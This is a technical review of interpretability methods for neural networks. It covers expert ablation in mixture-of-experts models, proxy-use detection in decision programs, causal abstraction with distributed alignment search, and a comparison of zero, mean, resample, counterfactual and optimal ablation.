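Zeroing A's output removes its contribution without replacing it. Masking A before the router selects experts causes another expert, C, to run in its place, so the result depends on how well C substitutes for A. A small effect from masking may mean that A does little or that C does nearly the same job.

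Swapping is the closest to resampling, since A still contributes but with information about another token. The analyst must decide what to do if the router didn't choose A for the donor token. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (Lu, Modarressi and colleagues, 2026) counts A's contribution as zero in that case and leaves the other experts' weights unchanged. With randomly drawn donor tokens and evenly used experts, this rule would turn about 94% of swaps in a Qwen3 layer into zeroing.

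Lu and colleagues chose their donors instead. They gave the model prompts such as "Virginia State Route 33 is located in" and added random noise to the tokens naming the subject, which reduced the model's preference for the right answer, Virginia, over a wrong one, Milan. They then restored one expert's contribution from a run without the noise. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, restoring a single expert in layer 44 produced 51.4% of the recovery from restoring the layer's whole expert block. In Mixtral, which runs two of eight experts per token, restoring the expert they selected helped less than restoring other active experts. But restoring the pair the router chose worked better than restoring other pairs, so the pair may be a more sensible component for Mixtral than the single expert.

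### Can usage statistics identify important experts?

Engineers sometimes delete experts to make a model smaller, and they often use usage statistics to choose which ones. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, tested whether such statistics predict the effects of an intervention in OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The four statistics were how often the router selects an expert, how large the expert's output is, how much that output varies, and how much weight the router gives the expert when it runs.

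They tested each statistic on five layers of each model, which made 60 combinations, and used 200 token positions for each combination. At every position they ranked the running experts by the statistic, zeroed the highest-ranked one, and recorded how much the model's loss on the next token increased. They then did the same with the lowest-ranked expert. If a statistic is a good guide to an expert's influence, zeroing the highest-ranked expert should increase the loss more than zeroing the lowest-ranked one.

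None of the 60 combinations passed both of the study's statistical tests after correction for multiple comparisons. All effect sizes were below d = 0.23, where d is the average difference in damage divided by the standard deviation of the differences. As a control, Engmann and colleagues ranked the experts by the weights that the router gave them on the specific token. This ranking worked only in the last layer of OLMoE, with d = 0.231.

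The contrast between the two results is weak. The best of the 60 combinations, in the last layer of Qwen1.5-MoE, had d = 0.222. Engmann and colleagues rejected it because it failed their second test, with a p-value of 0.036. Their control result had a p-value of 0.019 on the same test, which is also above its corrected threshold of 0.01. With 200 positions per combination, the study can rule out large effects but not small ones.

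It also measures only a conditional effect, because it compares experts that are running on the same token. How often the router selects an expert mostly affects the other factor in the formula, the probability that a token reaches that expert. If two experts matter equally when they run but the router uses one ten times as often, deleting that one will do about ten times as much damage overall. Usage could therefore help an engineer decide which expert to delete, even though it didn't predict which running expert mattered more on a particular token. Engmann and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't directly test the full procedure, in which engineers delete experts everywhere and then retrain the model.

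Another of their experiments suggests why the choice of statistic may often make little difference. They removed seven of the eight active experts from one OLMoE layer at a time. In the five layers they tested between layers 0 and 9, the average loss rose by at most 0.083 nats, equivalent to dividing the probability of the correct token by about 1.09. When removing seven of the eight active experts does so little harm, nearly any rule for choosing experts will look successful.

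In the last layer, the average rise was 0.431 nats. The median was still below 0.02, but the 95th percentile was 2.633 nats, enough to divide the correct token's probability by 14. Even among tokens that reach these experts, most barely depend on them, while a small minority depend on them heavily. An average conditional influence would not show this, so the whole distribution is worth reporting.

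### Removing groups of experts

Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, asked whether groups of experts specialize in particular subjects or languages. They studied Command A+, a model with 218 billion parameters that runs 8 of 128 experts per token, plus one shared expert that always runs. They picked 16 experts for each of six categories (maths, code, general reasoning, Arabic, Chinese and Spanish) based on the router's choices on different kinds of text. They registered these groups and their expected roles before intervening on any of them.

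They then masked one group at a time in every layer, so that other experts took over. A group counted as a specialized module if masking it damaged its own category more than masking 16 random experts did, and damaged every other category at most a third as much.

Only the Arabic group clearly met both criteria. Masking it raised the loss on Arabic text by 1.80 nats per token, compared with an upper limit of 0.64 for random groups. The largest increase on any other kind of text was 0.43 nats, on English. The Spanish and maths groups also met both criteria if measurement uncertainty is ignored, but Spanish passed by only 0.002, and code missed by 0.009.

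The results for code also depended on which output was measured. Masking the code experts made no difference to the model's accuracy on 60 programming problems but raised the loss on the text of those problems by 1.29 nats. Salomone and colleagues note that 60 problems are too few to rule out a modest drop in accuracy.

Heavy use was a poor guide to importance here as well. Masking up to 32 of the experts that the different categories shared most reduced accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by only about 11 percentage points. Salomone and colleagues conclude that these experts are redundant. That is plausible, but masking always makes other experts run in their place, so the experiment doesn't show how much the shared experts contribute when they run. The 11-point drop is also a rough estimate, because it comes from only 80 questions.

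### Removing a single expert

Single experts can have much larger effects in a model whose experts are very simple. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) trained small models (76 to 84 million parameters) with 1,024 experts in each of eight layers. Each expert reads one direction in the token's vector and writes along one direction. The router represents tokens and experts as points in a shared space and selects the experts closest to the token by angle.

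For a given prompt, Ternovtsii and Bilak found the experts the router was using and zeroed the most heavily weighted one in each layer, one layer at a time. With the prompt "The patient was diagnosed with a serious", zeroing one expert in layer 6 reduced the probability of "brain" as the next word from 15.6% to 3.9%. The KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after was 0.468, the largest they report for these knockouts. The average KL divergence for layer 6 knockouts across prompts was 0.162.

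They also masked experts that they had linked to a type of word. Masking one expert for words about time reduced the probability of such words by 33.7%, and masking one for places reduced the probability of geographic words by 23.2%. Masking the experts for numbers and for connectives like "moreover" had almost no effect. Ternovtsii and Bilak attribute this to the router, which rarely selected those two experts on the test prompts. The near-zero effects therefore come mostly from prompts on which the experts never ran, and don't show that the experts are useless.

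The same problem affects their control. They masked a randomly chosen expert, found no measurable effect, and present this as evidence that the targeted effects are specific. But the router runs only a handful of the 1,024 experts on each token, so a random expert would almost never have been active. A fairer comparison would mask another expert that was active on the same prompt. Lu and colleagues used active experts as controls for this reason, and Engmann and colleagues compared only active experts.

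### Running the experts that the router leaves out

Yoon and colleagues forced unselected experts to run, which is the opposite of a knockout. They took correct solutions to maths problems that the models had generated, and changed the choice of experts at one token and one layer at a time. For each token, they sampled 32 alternative sets from the 32 experts with the highest scores, keeping each set the same size as the router's normal selection. They then compared the probability of the solution's next token under each set.

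In the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the choice of experts hardly mattered for 79% of tokens, because nearly every set gave the correct next token a probability close to 1. Yoon and colleagues call 7% of tokens fragile, meaning that the alternative sets gave the correct token an average probability of 50% or less. For these tokens, the router's choice gave the correct token a probability of 40.2%, and the best alternative gave it 60.6%. The router's choice was the best of the 33 sets only 0.8% of the time. Yoon and colleagues found similar patterns in GPT-OSS-20B, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and OLMoE.

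These numbers make the router look worse than it is. The researchers picked the best of 32 random alternatives after seeing the correct token, which the router can't do, and the best of 32 will usually beat any single choice. The router's set ranked in the top ten 36.7% of the time, slightly more often than the 30% expected by chance, so on fragile tokens its choices are closer to average than to bad.

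A further experiment gives better evidence that some of the unused sets are useful. Yoon and colleagues retrained only the last layer's router, less than 0.001% of the model's parameters, to prefer the better sets. This changed the results of both Qwen3-30B-A3B and GPT-OSS-20B on competition maths problems, although every expert stayed the same. So at least some experts produce useful outputs on tokens that the router normally sends elsewhere, and donor values from such tokens aren't necessarily meaningless. But the experiment covers only experts that the router already scored fairly highly. A donor drawn from all tokens could be much further from anything the expert learned to handle.

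## What counts as a component, and why does the choice matter?

Researchers have to decide what to treat as a component before they can measure its influence. In Mixtral, for example, a pair of experts seemed a more sensible choice than a single expert. Datta and colleagues developed the measure to find out whether a program relies on information it isn't supposed to use, and the same decision was central to that problem.

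### Proxy use

A proxy for a protected attribute (such as race, religion or pregnancy) is something that predicts that attribute. Datta and colleagues say a program has proxy use of an attribute if one of its components both predicts the attribute and influences the decision. A program that predicts who is pregnant but doesn't use the prediction in its decision doesn't have proxy use of pregnancy.

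They measure prediction with normalized mutual information, which is based on entropy, the amount of uncertainty about a quantity in bits. If A is the component's value and Z is the protected attribute, their association is

d(A, Z) = 1 − [H(A|Z) + H(Z|A)] / H(A, Z).

H(A|Z) is the uncertainty that remains about A once Z is known, H(Z|A) is the reverse, and H(A, Z) is the uncertainty about the pair. The association is 1 if A and Z determine each other and 0 if they are independent. For two yes/no quantities that are each true half the time, it is 0.36 if they agree for 90% of people and about 0.1 if they agree for 75%. A program has (ε, δ)-proxy use if some component has an association of at least ε and an influence of at least δ.

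The formula requires prediction in both directions because almost any attribute can be predicted from enough data. If only the last digit of a postcode reveals race, a program that uses only the first digit shouldn't count as using race. The whole postcode predicts race but can't be predicted from it, so the association between the two is low.

In the retailer's program, suppose that 10% of customers are pregnant, that half of all customers usually look at adverts, and that a purchase history has an entropy of 20 bits. The components then have these scores:

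| Component | Association with pregnancy | Influence on the advert |
|---|---|---|
| Whole purchase history | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Test for vitamins and lotion | 1 | 0.18 |
| Test for looking at adverts | 0 | 0.5 |
| Final choice of advert | 0 | 0.5 |

Only the test for vitamins and lotion scores well on both measures. An auditor cannot learn anything about pregnancy from the final choice of advert, and so needs the code to find the test. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) describes a bank that hides its use of race in the same way, by offering loans to people who have shown little interest in borrowing.

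Proxy use isn't always wrong. A lender may have good reasons to consider income even if income predicts race. Datta and colleagues leave people to decide whether a proxy use is acceptable, and use the measure to show them which part of the program to judge.

### An impossibility theorem

It would be convenient to define proxy use by a program's behaviour alone, so that two programs with the same outputs always got the same verdict. Datta and colleagues prove that no such definition can have all four of these properties:

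- Explicit use: if the protected attribute is itself an input and influences the output, the program has proxy use of it.
- Preprocessing: if a program has proxy use, it still has it after someone replaces one input with a calculation that always gives the same value from the other inputs.
- Dummy: adding or removing an input that the program ignores makes no difference.
- Independence: if the inputs together reveal nothing about the attribute, the program doesn't have proxy use of it.

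The proof uses three bits, X, Y and Z, where Z is the protected attribute. X and Z are independent coin tosses, and Y = X xor Z, which is 1 when X and Z differ and 0 when they match.

| X | Z | Y = X xor Z | Y xor Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

You can think of Y as an encrypted copy of X, with Z as the key. The last column decrypts it, so it is identical to X. The argument has five steps:

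1. Take a program that receives Y and Z and returns Y xor Z. Flipping Z always flips the output, so by explicit use the program has proxy use of Z.
2. Give the program X as an extra input that it ignores. By the dummy property, it still has proxy use.
3. Replace Y with the calculation X xor Z. By preprocessing, the program still has proxy use, but it now returns (X xor Z) xor Z, which is just X.
4. The output no longer depends on Z, so remove Z from the inputs. By the dummy property, the program that receives X and returns X has proxy use of Z.
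5. X is independent of Z, so by independence this program doesn't have proxy use of Z. That is a contradiction.

Preprocessing looks like the weakest of the four properties. Datta and colleagues justify it by saying that a program shouldn't escape blame by predicting the protected attribute instead of reading it, but step 3 replaces Y, which isn't the protected attribute. However, the proof also works if step 3 replaces Z instead. Z equals X xor Y, so the replacement gives Y xor (X xor Y) = X. Y is then the ignored input, and the contradiction is the same.

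### Relying on the program's text

Datta and colleagues respond by defining a component as an expression that appears in the program's code. The preprocessing property applies only when someone writes the new calculation into the program without simplifying the result. Under this definition, the program "(X xor Z) xor Z" has proxy use of Z. If an analyst replaces the second Z with a donor's value and leaves the first alone, the output changes half the time, so the second Z has an influence of 0.5. The program "X" has no such component and no proxy use.

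The drawback is that these two programs get different verdicts even though they always return the same output. The verdict on the longer program is defensible, since that program reads a protected attribute it doesn't need. But the attribute doesn't affect how anyone is treated, and an engineer who tidied up the code would remove the violation without changing any decisions.

A retailer could also exploit the definition. Its program could first check whether a customer looks at adverts, then use one pair of products to detect pregnancy among those who do and a different, equally reliable pair among those who don't. Every customer would get the same advert as before, but the program would now contain two pregnancy tests. Each would decide the advert for half the customers, so each would have an influence of 0.09 instead of 0.18. An auditor with a threshold of δ = 0.1 would flag the original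 test but neither of the new ones. Datta and colleagues rule out this evasion by assuming that whoever runs the system cooperates with the audit.

Their software does ignore some differences in how an expression is written. It treats x₁ + x₂ + x₃ as the same sum in any order, so x₁ + x₃ can be a component even though its terms aren't adjacent. If an expression appears in several places, the software tries replacing it in every combination of those places. In "(X xor Z) xor Z", replacing either copy of Z alone affects the output, but replacing both together does not.

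### Finding and removing proxies

The detection algorithm goes through the expressions in a program, calculates the association and influence of each, and reports those that reach both thresholds. It finds every case of proxy use under the definition, but the search can be slow when there are many components to check. A decision tree has roughly as many components as expressions, but a sum of 20 terms has about a million, because any group of terms can be a component.

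If a person judges a reported case unacceptable, the repair algorithm replaces the component, or some expression within it, with a constant. (If the component is a guard, the algorithm can also replace part of the code that it guards.) Among the replacements that bring the association or the influence below its threshold, it picks the one that reduces accuracy the least. Replacing the whole component always works, because a constant can't predict anything. Each replacement makes the program shorter, so the process must eventually end.

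Datta and colleagues tried this on a decision tree they trained on 48,000 rows of census data (the UCI Adult dataset) to predict whether someone has a high income. They withheld marital status, but the tree used a strong proxy for it, relationship status, which records almost the same information in more detail. They removed that field too and trained a new tree. Its predictions had only a low association with marital status, yet one component still exceeded thresholds of ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.1. That component tested whether a person was 31 or younger, had their sex coded as 0, and had capital losses of no more than $1,882.50.

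Deleting all three fields might have made the tree much less accurate, whereas the repair algorithm removed the proxy and left most of the tree unchanged. The proxy's association of 0.1 is modest, although Datta and colleagues call it relatively strong. Two evenly split yes/no quantities have an association of 0.1 if they match for three-quarters of people, compared with half by chance.

Another case shows why it helps to know exactly which component is responsible. Datta and colleagues used a 1987 survey of Indonesian women to train a decision tree to predict contraceptive use, as an advertiser might, without including religion as an input. One of the tree's most influential components predicted that women under 31 with below-average education and fewer than four children would not use contraception. This component was also the one most closely associated with religion. A closer look showed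 that the education test inside it had an even stronger association and nearly as much influence. Datta and colleagues consider this potentially concerning because the advertiser would in effect be using education to infer religion.

The other tree predicted which Portuguese secondary-school students were likely to fail a class. It contained a proxy for alcohol use that combined short study hours with the father's education. The test for study hours alone was more influential than the combination and nearly as closely associated with drinking. The researchers judged this acceptable because study time is plainly relevant to grades. They would have been more worried if the father's education alone had been the proxy.

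To measure how much repair changed the predictions, they trained a second tree to predict students' alcohol use and inserted it at random positions in a tree that predicted grades. The detection algorithm was guaranteed to find the inserted proxy, and it did every time. After repair, the share of students who got the same prediction as before fell linearly as the proxy's influence increased.

The retailer's pregnancy test has an influence of 0.18, and replacing it with "false" changes the advert for 10% of customers. If half the customers were pregnant, the influence would be 0.5 and the replacement would change 50% of adverts. When a yes/no test affects every decision, replacing it with its more common value changes a share of decisions between half the influence and all of it, so influence is a fair guide to how many decisions a repair will change.

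### Components of a sum

Expressions in the text are a poor fit for a linear regression model such as β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + β₃X₃. Allowing any group of terms helps, but Yeom and colleagues point out that part of a term can make a stronger proxy than the whole term. That is why they also allow fractions of terms, which makes a component any sum

P = α₁β₁X₁ + … + αₙβₙXₙ,

where each α is between 0 and 1.

Suppose X₁ is the protected attribute Z plus unrelated noise N of equal variance, X₂ is N alone, and the model is X₁ − 2X₂. Yeom and colleagues measure association by the squared correlation with Z, which is 0.5 for the first term, 0 for the second, and 0.5 for the whole model. But the first term plus half of the second is X₁ − X₂, which equals Z. This component has an association of 1 and, by their measure based on squared changes, an influence of 0.5.

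There are infinitely many such components, so a program can't check them one by one. Yeom and colleagues treat each variable as an arrow whose length is its standard deviation, with the angles between arrows representing correlations. The components closely associated with race all lie inside a pair of cones around race's arrow, and the most influential of them is the longest. An approximate version of this search took less than a second. It never misses a proxy but sometimes flags a component that isn't one.

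They tested the method on a model that predicts violent crime in 1,994 US communities from 90 inputs. No single input had an association with race above 0.73, but a component made from 58 of them reached 0.85, with an influence of 0.34. They also built an approximation of the Chicago police's model for predicting who will be involved in a shooting, and found much weaker proxies. Even with the association threshold as low as 0.05, the most influential component the search found had an influence below 0.01.

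Under this definition, a component doesn't have to be a step the program carries out. The crime model, for example, never adds up those 58 terms separately from the rest. A term that predicts race but barely affects the output can combine with a term that affects the output but barely predicts race, and the combination may pass both thresholds. Yeom and colleagues count such a combination as a proxy. That is reasonable for a sum, because both terms contribute to the prediction, but similar combinations cause problems in neural networks.

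### Units in a neural network

A neural network written out as a program is a very long series of additions and multiplications, and few of its expressions mean anything to a reader. Datta and colleagues expected that deep networks would need new ways of choosing components. One option is to use the parts the network's designers built in, such as attention heads, MLP blocks and neurons. But a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and one piece of information may be spread across many neurons.

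Another option is a direction, which is a weighted combination of neurons. Suppose two neurons have the values (3, 1) on the original input and (1, 5) on the donor input. Replacing the first neuron gives (1, 1), and replacing the second gives (3, 5). An analyst can instead replace the neurons' sum, changing it from 4 to the donor's 6, and leave their difference of 2 unchanged. This gives (4, 2), in which neither neuron has its donor value. The three replacements can affect the output differently, even though they use the same two inputs. Researchers also train separate networks, called sparse autoencoders, to find large sets of directions, only a few of which are active at once, and use these directions, called features, as components.

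The best unit depends on how networks store information, which researchers disagree about. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) sets out three hypotheses: networks store information in individual neurons, in linear subspaces such as directions, or in an arbitrary non-linear form.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives an example that favours using directions as components over groups of neurons. A network takes two pairs of objects and reports whether they show the same relation, so it outputs yes if both pairs match or if neither does. An obvious algorithm for this task first computes whether each pair matches, which gives two intermediate values. Researchers couldn't find groups of neurons in the trained network that corresponded to these values, but they did find directions that corresponded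 to them after rotating the space of a layer's activations.

They found the rotation with a method called distributed alignment search. The analyst proposes an algorithm, replaces one of its intermediate values with the value from a donor input, and records its new output. The method then trains a mapping of the network's activations, here a rotation, so that replacing certain coordinates using the same two inputs makes the network produce that output too. The score is the percentage of replacements after which the network and the algorithm agree. Because the mapping defines the component, the search chooses the component by the effect of replacing it.

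### Can any network match any algorithm?

Sutter and colleagues prove that this method shows nothing if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated. Under five assumptions, some mapping makes any network match any algorithm perfectly:

- The possible inputs are countable, as sentences are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
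- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network already gives the same answers as the algorithm.

Roughly speaking, the second assumption makes each activation a unique label for its input. A sufficiently complicated mapping can use that label to look up what the algorithm would output after a swap, and the third assumption lets it select an activation that produces that output. The mapping then performs the computation that the analyst attributes to the network.

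The last assumption limits "any algorithm" to algorithms for the task that the network already performs. The theorem still causes problems for measuring influence, because two algorithms for the same task can have intermediate values with very different influences, and an analyst who is free to use any mapping could find a component to match either of them.

Unlike the theorem, the experiments include networks that can't do the task. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models on completing sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm has one intermediate value, which records the order in which the names appear. With a non-linear mapping, models with random weights matched the algorithm on 100% of swaps. In the largest model tested (410 million parameters), the accuracy of a linear mapping instead rose and fell with the model's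 ability to do the task.

In a small network that compared pairs of objects, linear mappings worked much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, which seemed to show where the network stored the intermediate values. With non-linear mappings, the difference between layers disappeared. Non-linear mappings also reached over 80% on a version of this network with random weights. But for an algorithm that copies the first object and compares it later, every type of mapping stayed near 50%. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their mappings.

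One answer to the theorem is to test the mapping on new cases. Sutter and colleagues describe their proof as a form of extreme overfitting, and it doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn the mapping from limited data. When they trained a mapping on sentences with one set of names, it did badly on sentences with another set. Testing on new cases is useful but not sufficient, because the mappings for random models worked on new sentences that used familiar names.

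The other answer is to limit which mappings count. Geiger and colleagues say a network implements an algorithm only relative to a permitted class of mappings, and that the choice of class should depend on what the explanation is for. They favour judging explanations by how well they generalize and predict. They also note that, as of 2025, nobody had found a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly, although researchers have found non-linear storage in small recurrent networks. If large models store most information as directions, restricting the search to linear mappings loses little. Sutter and colleagues think the evidence for non-linear storage is stronger than this, and they see no principled way to decide how complicated a mapping should be.

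### Directions that join unrelated parts

Linear mappings can mislead too. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model that uses grammar correctly, where a direction in one layer determines whether the next verb is singular or plural. They then imagine adding a neuron to that layer that records whether the subject of a sentence is male or female. Nothing later in the network reads this neuron, so the model behaves exactly as before.

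Suppose the new neuron has the value −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman". The verb direction has the value −1 for a singular subject, and any value above 0 produces a plural verb. The original sentence is about a man, so its values are (−3, −1). The donor sentence is about a woman, so its values are (3, −1). The analyst replaces the sum of the two values, which changes from −4 to 2, and keeps their difference at −2. The new values are (0, 2). The verb direction is now above 0, so the model writes "are" after "the man next to the counter".

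The combined direction predicts gender and influences the verb, so it would pass both tests for proxy use, even though the unmodified model never uses gender to choose between "is" and "are". In the crime model, both terms of a combination contributed to the prediction, but here one half only carries information about the donor into the other half.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues report that distributed alignment search finds such features in practice, in tasks on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear mappings only slightly more flexible than rotations. In the imaginary model, an analyst could expose the problem by swapping the two halves separately. Replacing the gender neuron alone has no effect, and neither does replacing the verb direction alone when both subjects are singular. In a real network, the directions aren't already separated, and the researchers concede that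 it is hard to define what it means for two directions to operate independently.

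## How does resampling compare with other ways of ablating a neural network?

Ablating a component means replacing its value so that it no longer carries its usual information about the input, and researchers do this in several ways. Resample ablation takes the replacement from a random donor input. It applies to activations the operation that Datta and colleagues defined in 2017. Li and Janson (2024) note in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* that older work on the importance of a model's inputs used the same technique, and cite Datta, Sen and Zick (2016) as an example.

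The main difference is in the scoring. Researchers who ablate networks rarely count changed decisions. They usually pick a loss function L that measures how far the ablated output is from the original, and average it over inputs. For resampling, the average is

Δ = E[L(p₂(X, p₁(X′)), p(X))].

Li and Janson call Δ the ablation loss gap and use KL divergence for L. If L is instead 1 when the two outputs differ and 0 when they match, Δ equals the resampled influence ι.

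### Five replacement values

Each method puts something different in place of p₁(x), the component's value on input x:

| Ablation | Ablated output | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | p₂(x, 0) | What if the component added nothing? |
| Mean | p₂(x, E[p₁(X′)]) | What if it always gave its average value? |
| Resample | p₂(x, p₁(X′)) | What if it described another random input? |
| Counterfactual | p₂(x, p₁(π(x))) | What if it described a version of x with one relevant detail changed? |
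| Optimal | p₂(x, a*) | How well could the rest of the system do without the component's information? |

In the fourth row, π is a rule for editing the input. In the last, a* is the constant that minimizes the average loss:

a* = argminₐ E[L(p₂(X, a), p(X))].

Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero. In a transformer, this is equivalent to deleting the component, because the residual stream is a sum. Mean ablation is equivalent to deleting the component and adding a fixed vector in its place.

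But zero doesn't always mean "no information". If the lender's program records a passed savings check as 1 and a failed one as 0, zero ablation makes every applicant fail the check, and with the codes reversed it would make every applicant pass. The mean can be just as unsuitable, because it may be a value the check can't give. With a pass as 1, the savings check has a mean of 0.55, so a program that treated anything above 0.5 as a pass would pass everyone.

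Counterfactual ablation replaces a component's value on one prompt with its value on a second, related prompt. In the indirect object identification task, for example, the language model GPT-2 small is given "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" and continues with "John". The second prompt uses different names. The component's value on that prompt still reflects the grammar and the position of each word, so the replacement tests only whether the component carries information about the names. Researchers have to devise a suitable way to write the second prompt for each task, and Li and Janson point out that some tasks may not have one.

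No formula gives the optimal constant for a network, so Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent.

### Deleting information and inserting it

Li and Janson call an ablation total if the replacement value is statistically independent of the input x. Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation are all total. Counterfactual ablation is partial, because the counterfactual input π(x) keeps most of x. Adding random noise to the component's value is also partial, because it leaves some of the original value.

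A replacement deletes information that the rest of the network would have used, which can damage the output. It may also damage the output by inserting false information, which Li and Janson call spoofing. The false information can make the network process x as if it were a different input. It can also conflict with other components' information about x and so put later layers in a state that never occurred in training.

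Suppose a classifier has two possible inputs and relies entirely on one component to tell them apart. Without that component's information, a sensible classifier would give each label a probability of 50%. If resampling instead gives the component its value from the other input, the classifier becomes certain of the wrong label, and the KL divergence between its original and new outputs is infinite.

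If the classifier is normally 99% sure instead of certain, a 50/50 answer has a KL divergence of 0.64 from the original. A donor from the other input gives 4.50, and since half of the donors come from that input, resampling averages 2.25, or 3.5 times the loss from deletion alone. The difference disappears if the score counts changed answers instead, because a 50/50 guess and a random donor each give the wrong label half the time. So the measured damage from false information depends heavily on whether the score penalizes confident mistakes.

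The information a total ablation deletes also depends on where the donor values come from. If they all come from prompts that ask for an indirect object, resampling removes information about which names appear, but not the information that the answer should be a name. The same is true of replacing values with a mean or an optimal constant calculated from those prompts.

### Why the best constant never does worse than resampling

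Li and Janson prove that no total ablation can have a smaller gap than optimal ablation. For resampling the argument is short:

1. Let g(a) be the average loss when the component has the value a on every input.
2. Resampling draws a donor value A independently of X. Among the runs in which A happens to equal a, the inputs therefore have their usual distribution, and the average loss is g(a).
3. The gap for resampling is the average of g(A) over all donors.
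4. An average can't be smaller than the minimum, which is g(a*).

The argument works for any loss, including a count of changed decisions, so it applies to the lender. Suppose the savings check always returns "fail". The 10% of applicants who have low incomes and pass the check lose their loans, and nobody else is affected. If the check always returns "pass", the 30% with low incomes who fail it gain loans. Weighting these by the shares of donors who fail and pass gives the same influence as before:

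0.45 × 0.10 + 0.55 × 0.30 = 0.21.

The best constant is "fail", which gives a gap of 0.10. Both methods remove everything the check reveals about the applicant, so Li and Janson would attribute the other 0.11 to false information. The constant "fail" also gives false information about applicants who pass, because a yes/no check has no value that means "unknown". Li and Janson accept that optimal ablation can't always avoid this kind of spoofing.

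The proof doesn't show that every constant is better than resampling. In the version of the program that treats 0.55 as a pass, mean ablation changes 30% of decisions. Zero ablation changes 10%, the minimum, but only because the programmer happened to record a fail as 0.

The mean is the best constant when the output is a weighted sum of components' values and the loss is the squared change in the output. The gap for resampling is then twice the gap for the mean, and this factor of two arises for the same reason as the one Yeom and colleagues dropped. In a network, later layers transform the value in more complicated ways, so the mean can be a poor choice.

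### Results on GPT-2 small

Li and Janson measured the gap for the attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small on indirect object identification. For each component, they divided the optimal gap by the gap from each of the other methods, then took the median across components. They also compared each method's ranking of the components with the ranking from counterfactual ablation.

| Ablation | Optimal gap as a share of this gap | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
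|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, resampling gave a gap more than five times the optimal one. By Li and Janson's argument, most of the damage from resampling on this task comes from inserted information. For a weighted sum with squared changes, the optimal gap would be 100% of the gap from using the mean and 50% of the gap from resampling. Both measured shares are much lower, but their ratio is still close to two.

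The ranking of components agreed with counterfactual ablation almost equally well whether it came from the mean or from resampling, so an analyst who only wants to know which components matter most may lose little by resampling. Li and Janson use counterfactual ablation as a benchmark because the edited prompt is so similar to the original that its values rarely conflict with the other components, but agreement with it doesn't prove that a ranking is accurate.

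They also looked for circuits, which are small parts of a network that can do a task with everything else ablated. For circuits of 1,000 connections, ablating the rest of the network with optimal constants gave a gap 32% lower than with counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than with mean ablation and 88% lower than with resampling.

Another comparison used circuits that other researchers had worked out by hand. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size found by a search had a gap 29% lower than the handmade circuit's. Under the other methods, the search found circuits with fewer connections and gaps 84% to 85% lower. Li and Janson think the handmade circuits are roughly right and that the other methods exaggerate their faults. The circuits may instead be incomplete, with the fitted constants compensating for some of what is missing. Although the constants can't carry information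 about a particular prompt, they can carry whatever is useful for all prompts.

### Zero, mean and resampling in other studies

García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) also found zero ablation too destructive in GPT-2 small. In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, they tried to shrink the model until it could do just one task. They went through the components from last layer to first and removed each one whose ablation raised the KL divergence by less than a threshold.

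One task was to predict the last letter of an acronym, as in "The Chief Executive Officer (CEO)". With mean ablation, the model kept 100% accuracy after a third of its parameters were removed (not counting those that convert tokens to vectors and back), using only two attention heads and all the MLP blocks. With zero ablation, accuracy collapsed once more than about 20% were removed.

The reduced models lacked many heads that earlier researchers had identified as important. On indirect object identification, a reduced model with 100% accuracy kept only 57% of those heads. García-Carrasco and colleagues suggest that some heads mattered in earlier work because the researchers used other kinds of ablation, such as resampling, and that a head's average output is sometimes enough to perform its function. So two analysts using different kinds of ablation can disagree about whether a head is important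 without either having made a mistake.

Van Breda and Acar (2026), in *Explaining the Explainer*, recommend replacing components with their mean over resampling, but they use "resampling" in a different sense. They studied a transformer that receives data points and writes a formula to fit them, and looked for the components that produce particular operators, such as sine. When they replaced every component they were studying with its mean, sine never appeared among the model's top three choices. With what they call resample patching, it still appeared there 24% of the time. Using the mean also gave smaller circuits for sine, with 52 or 57 components instead of 62 or 63.

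They computed the resample patch for each equation by replacing sine with various other operators and averaging the component's values over the edited versions. This is a form of counterfactual ablation, and it keeps everything else about the equation. Their means came from 1,000 equations in the training data, so the two methods differ in how much of the original equation they preserve. Because the resample patch is also an average, we can't tell from the experiment how a value from a single random donor would have performed.

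van Breda and Acar also show that the effects of single components can be a bad guide to groups. They ranked components by how much the score for sine fell when they replaced each one alone with its mean. They then started with every component replaced and restored them in order of rank. The first 50 brought no improvement.

### When is resampling the better choice?

Optimal constants are best justified when an analyst wants to know whether a network needs a component's information. A large gap under resampling doesn't show that it does, because false information from the resampled value may have caused the gap. If the gap is near zero, the network doesn't need the information, since the gap under optimal constants can't be larger. An analyst with thousands of components can therefore resample them all first and fit constants only for those with large gaps.

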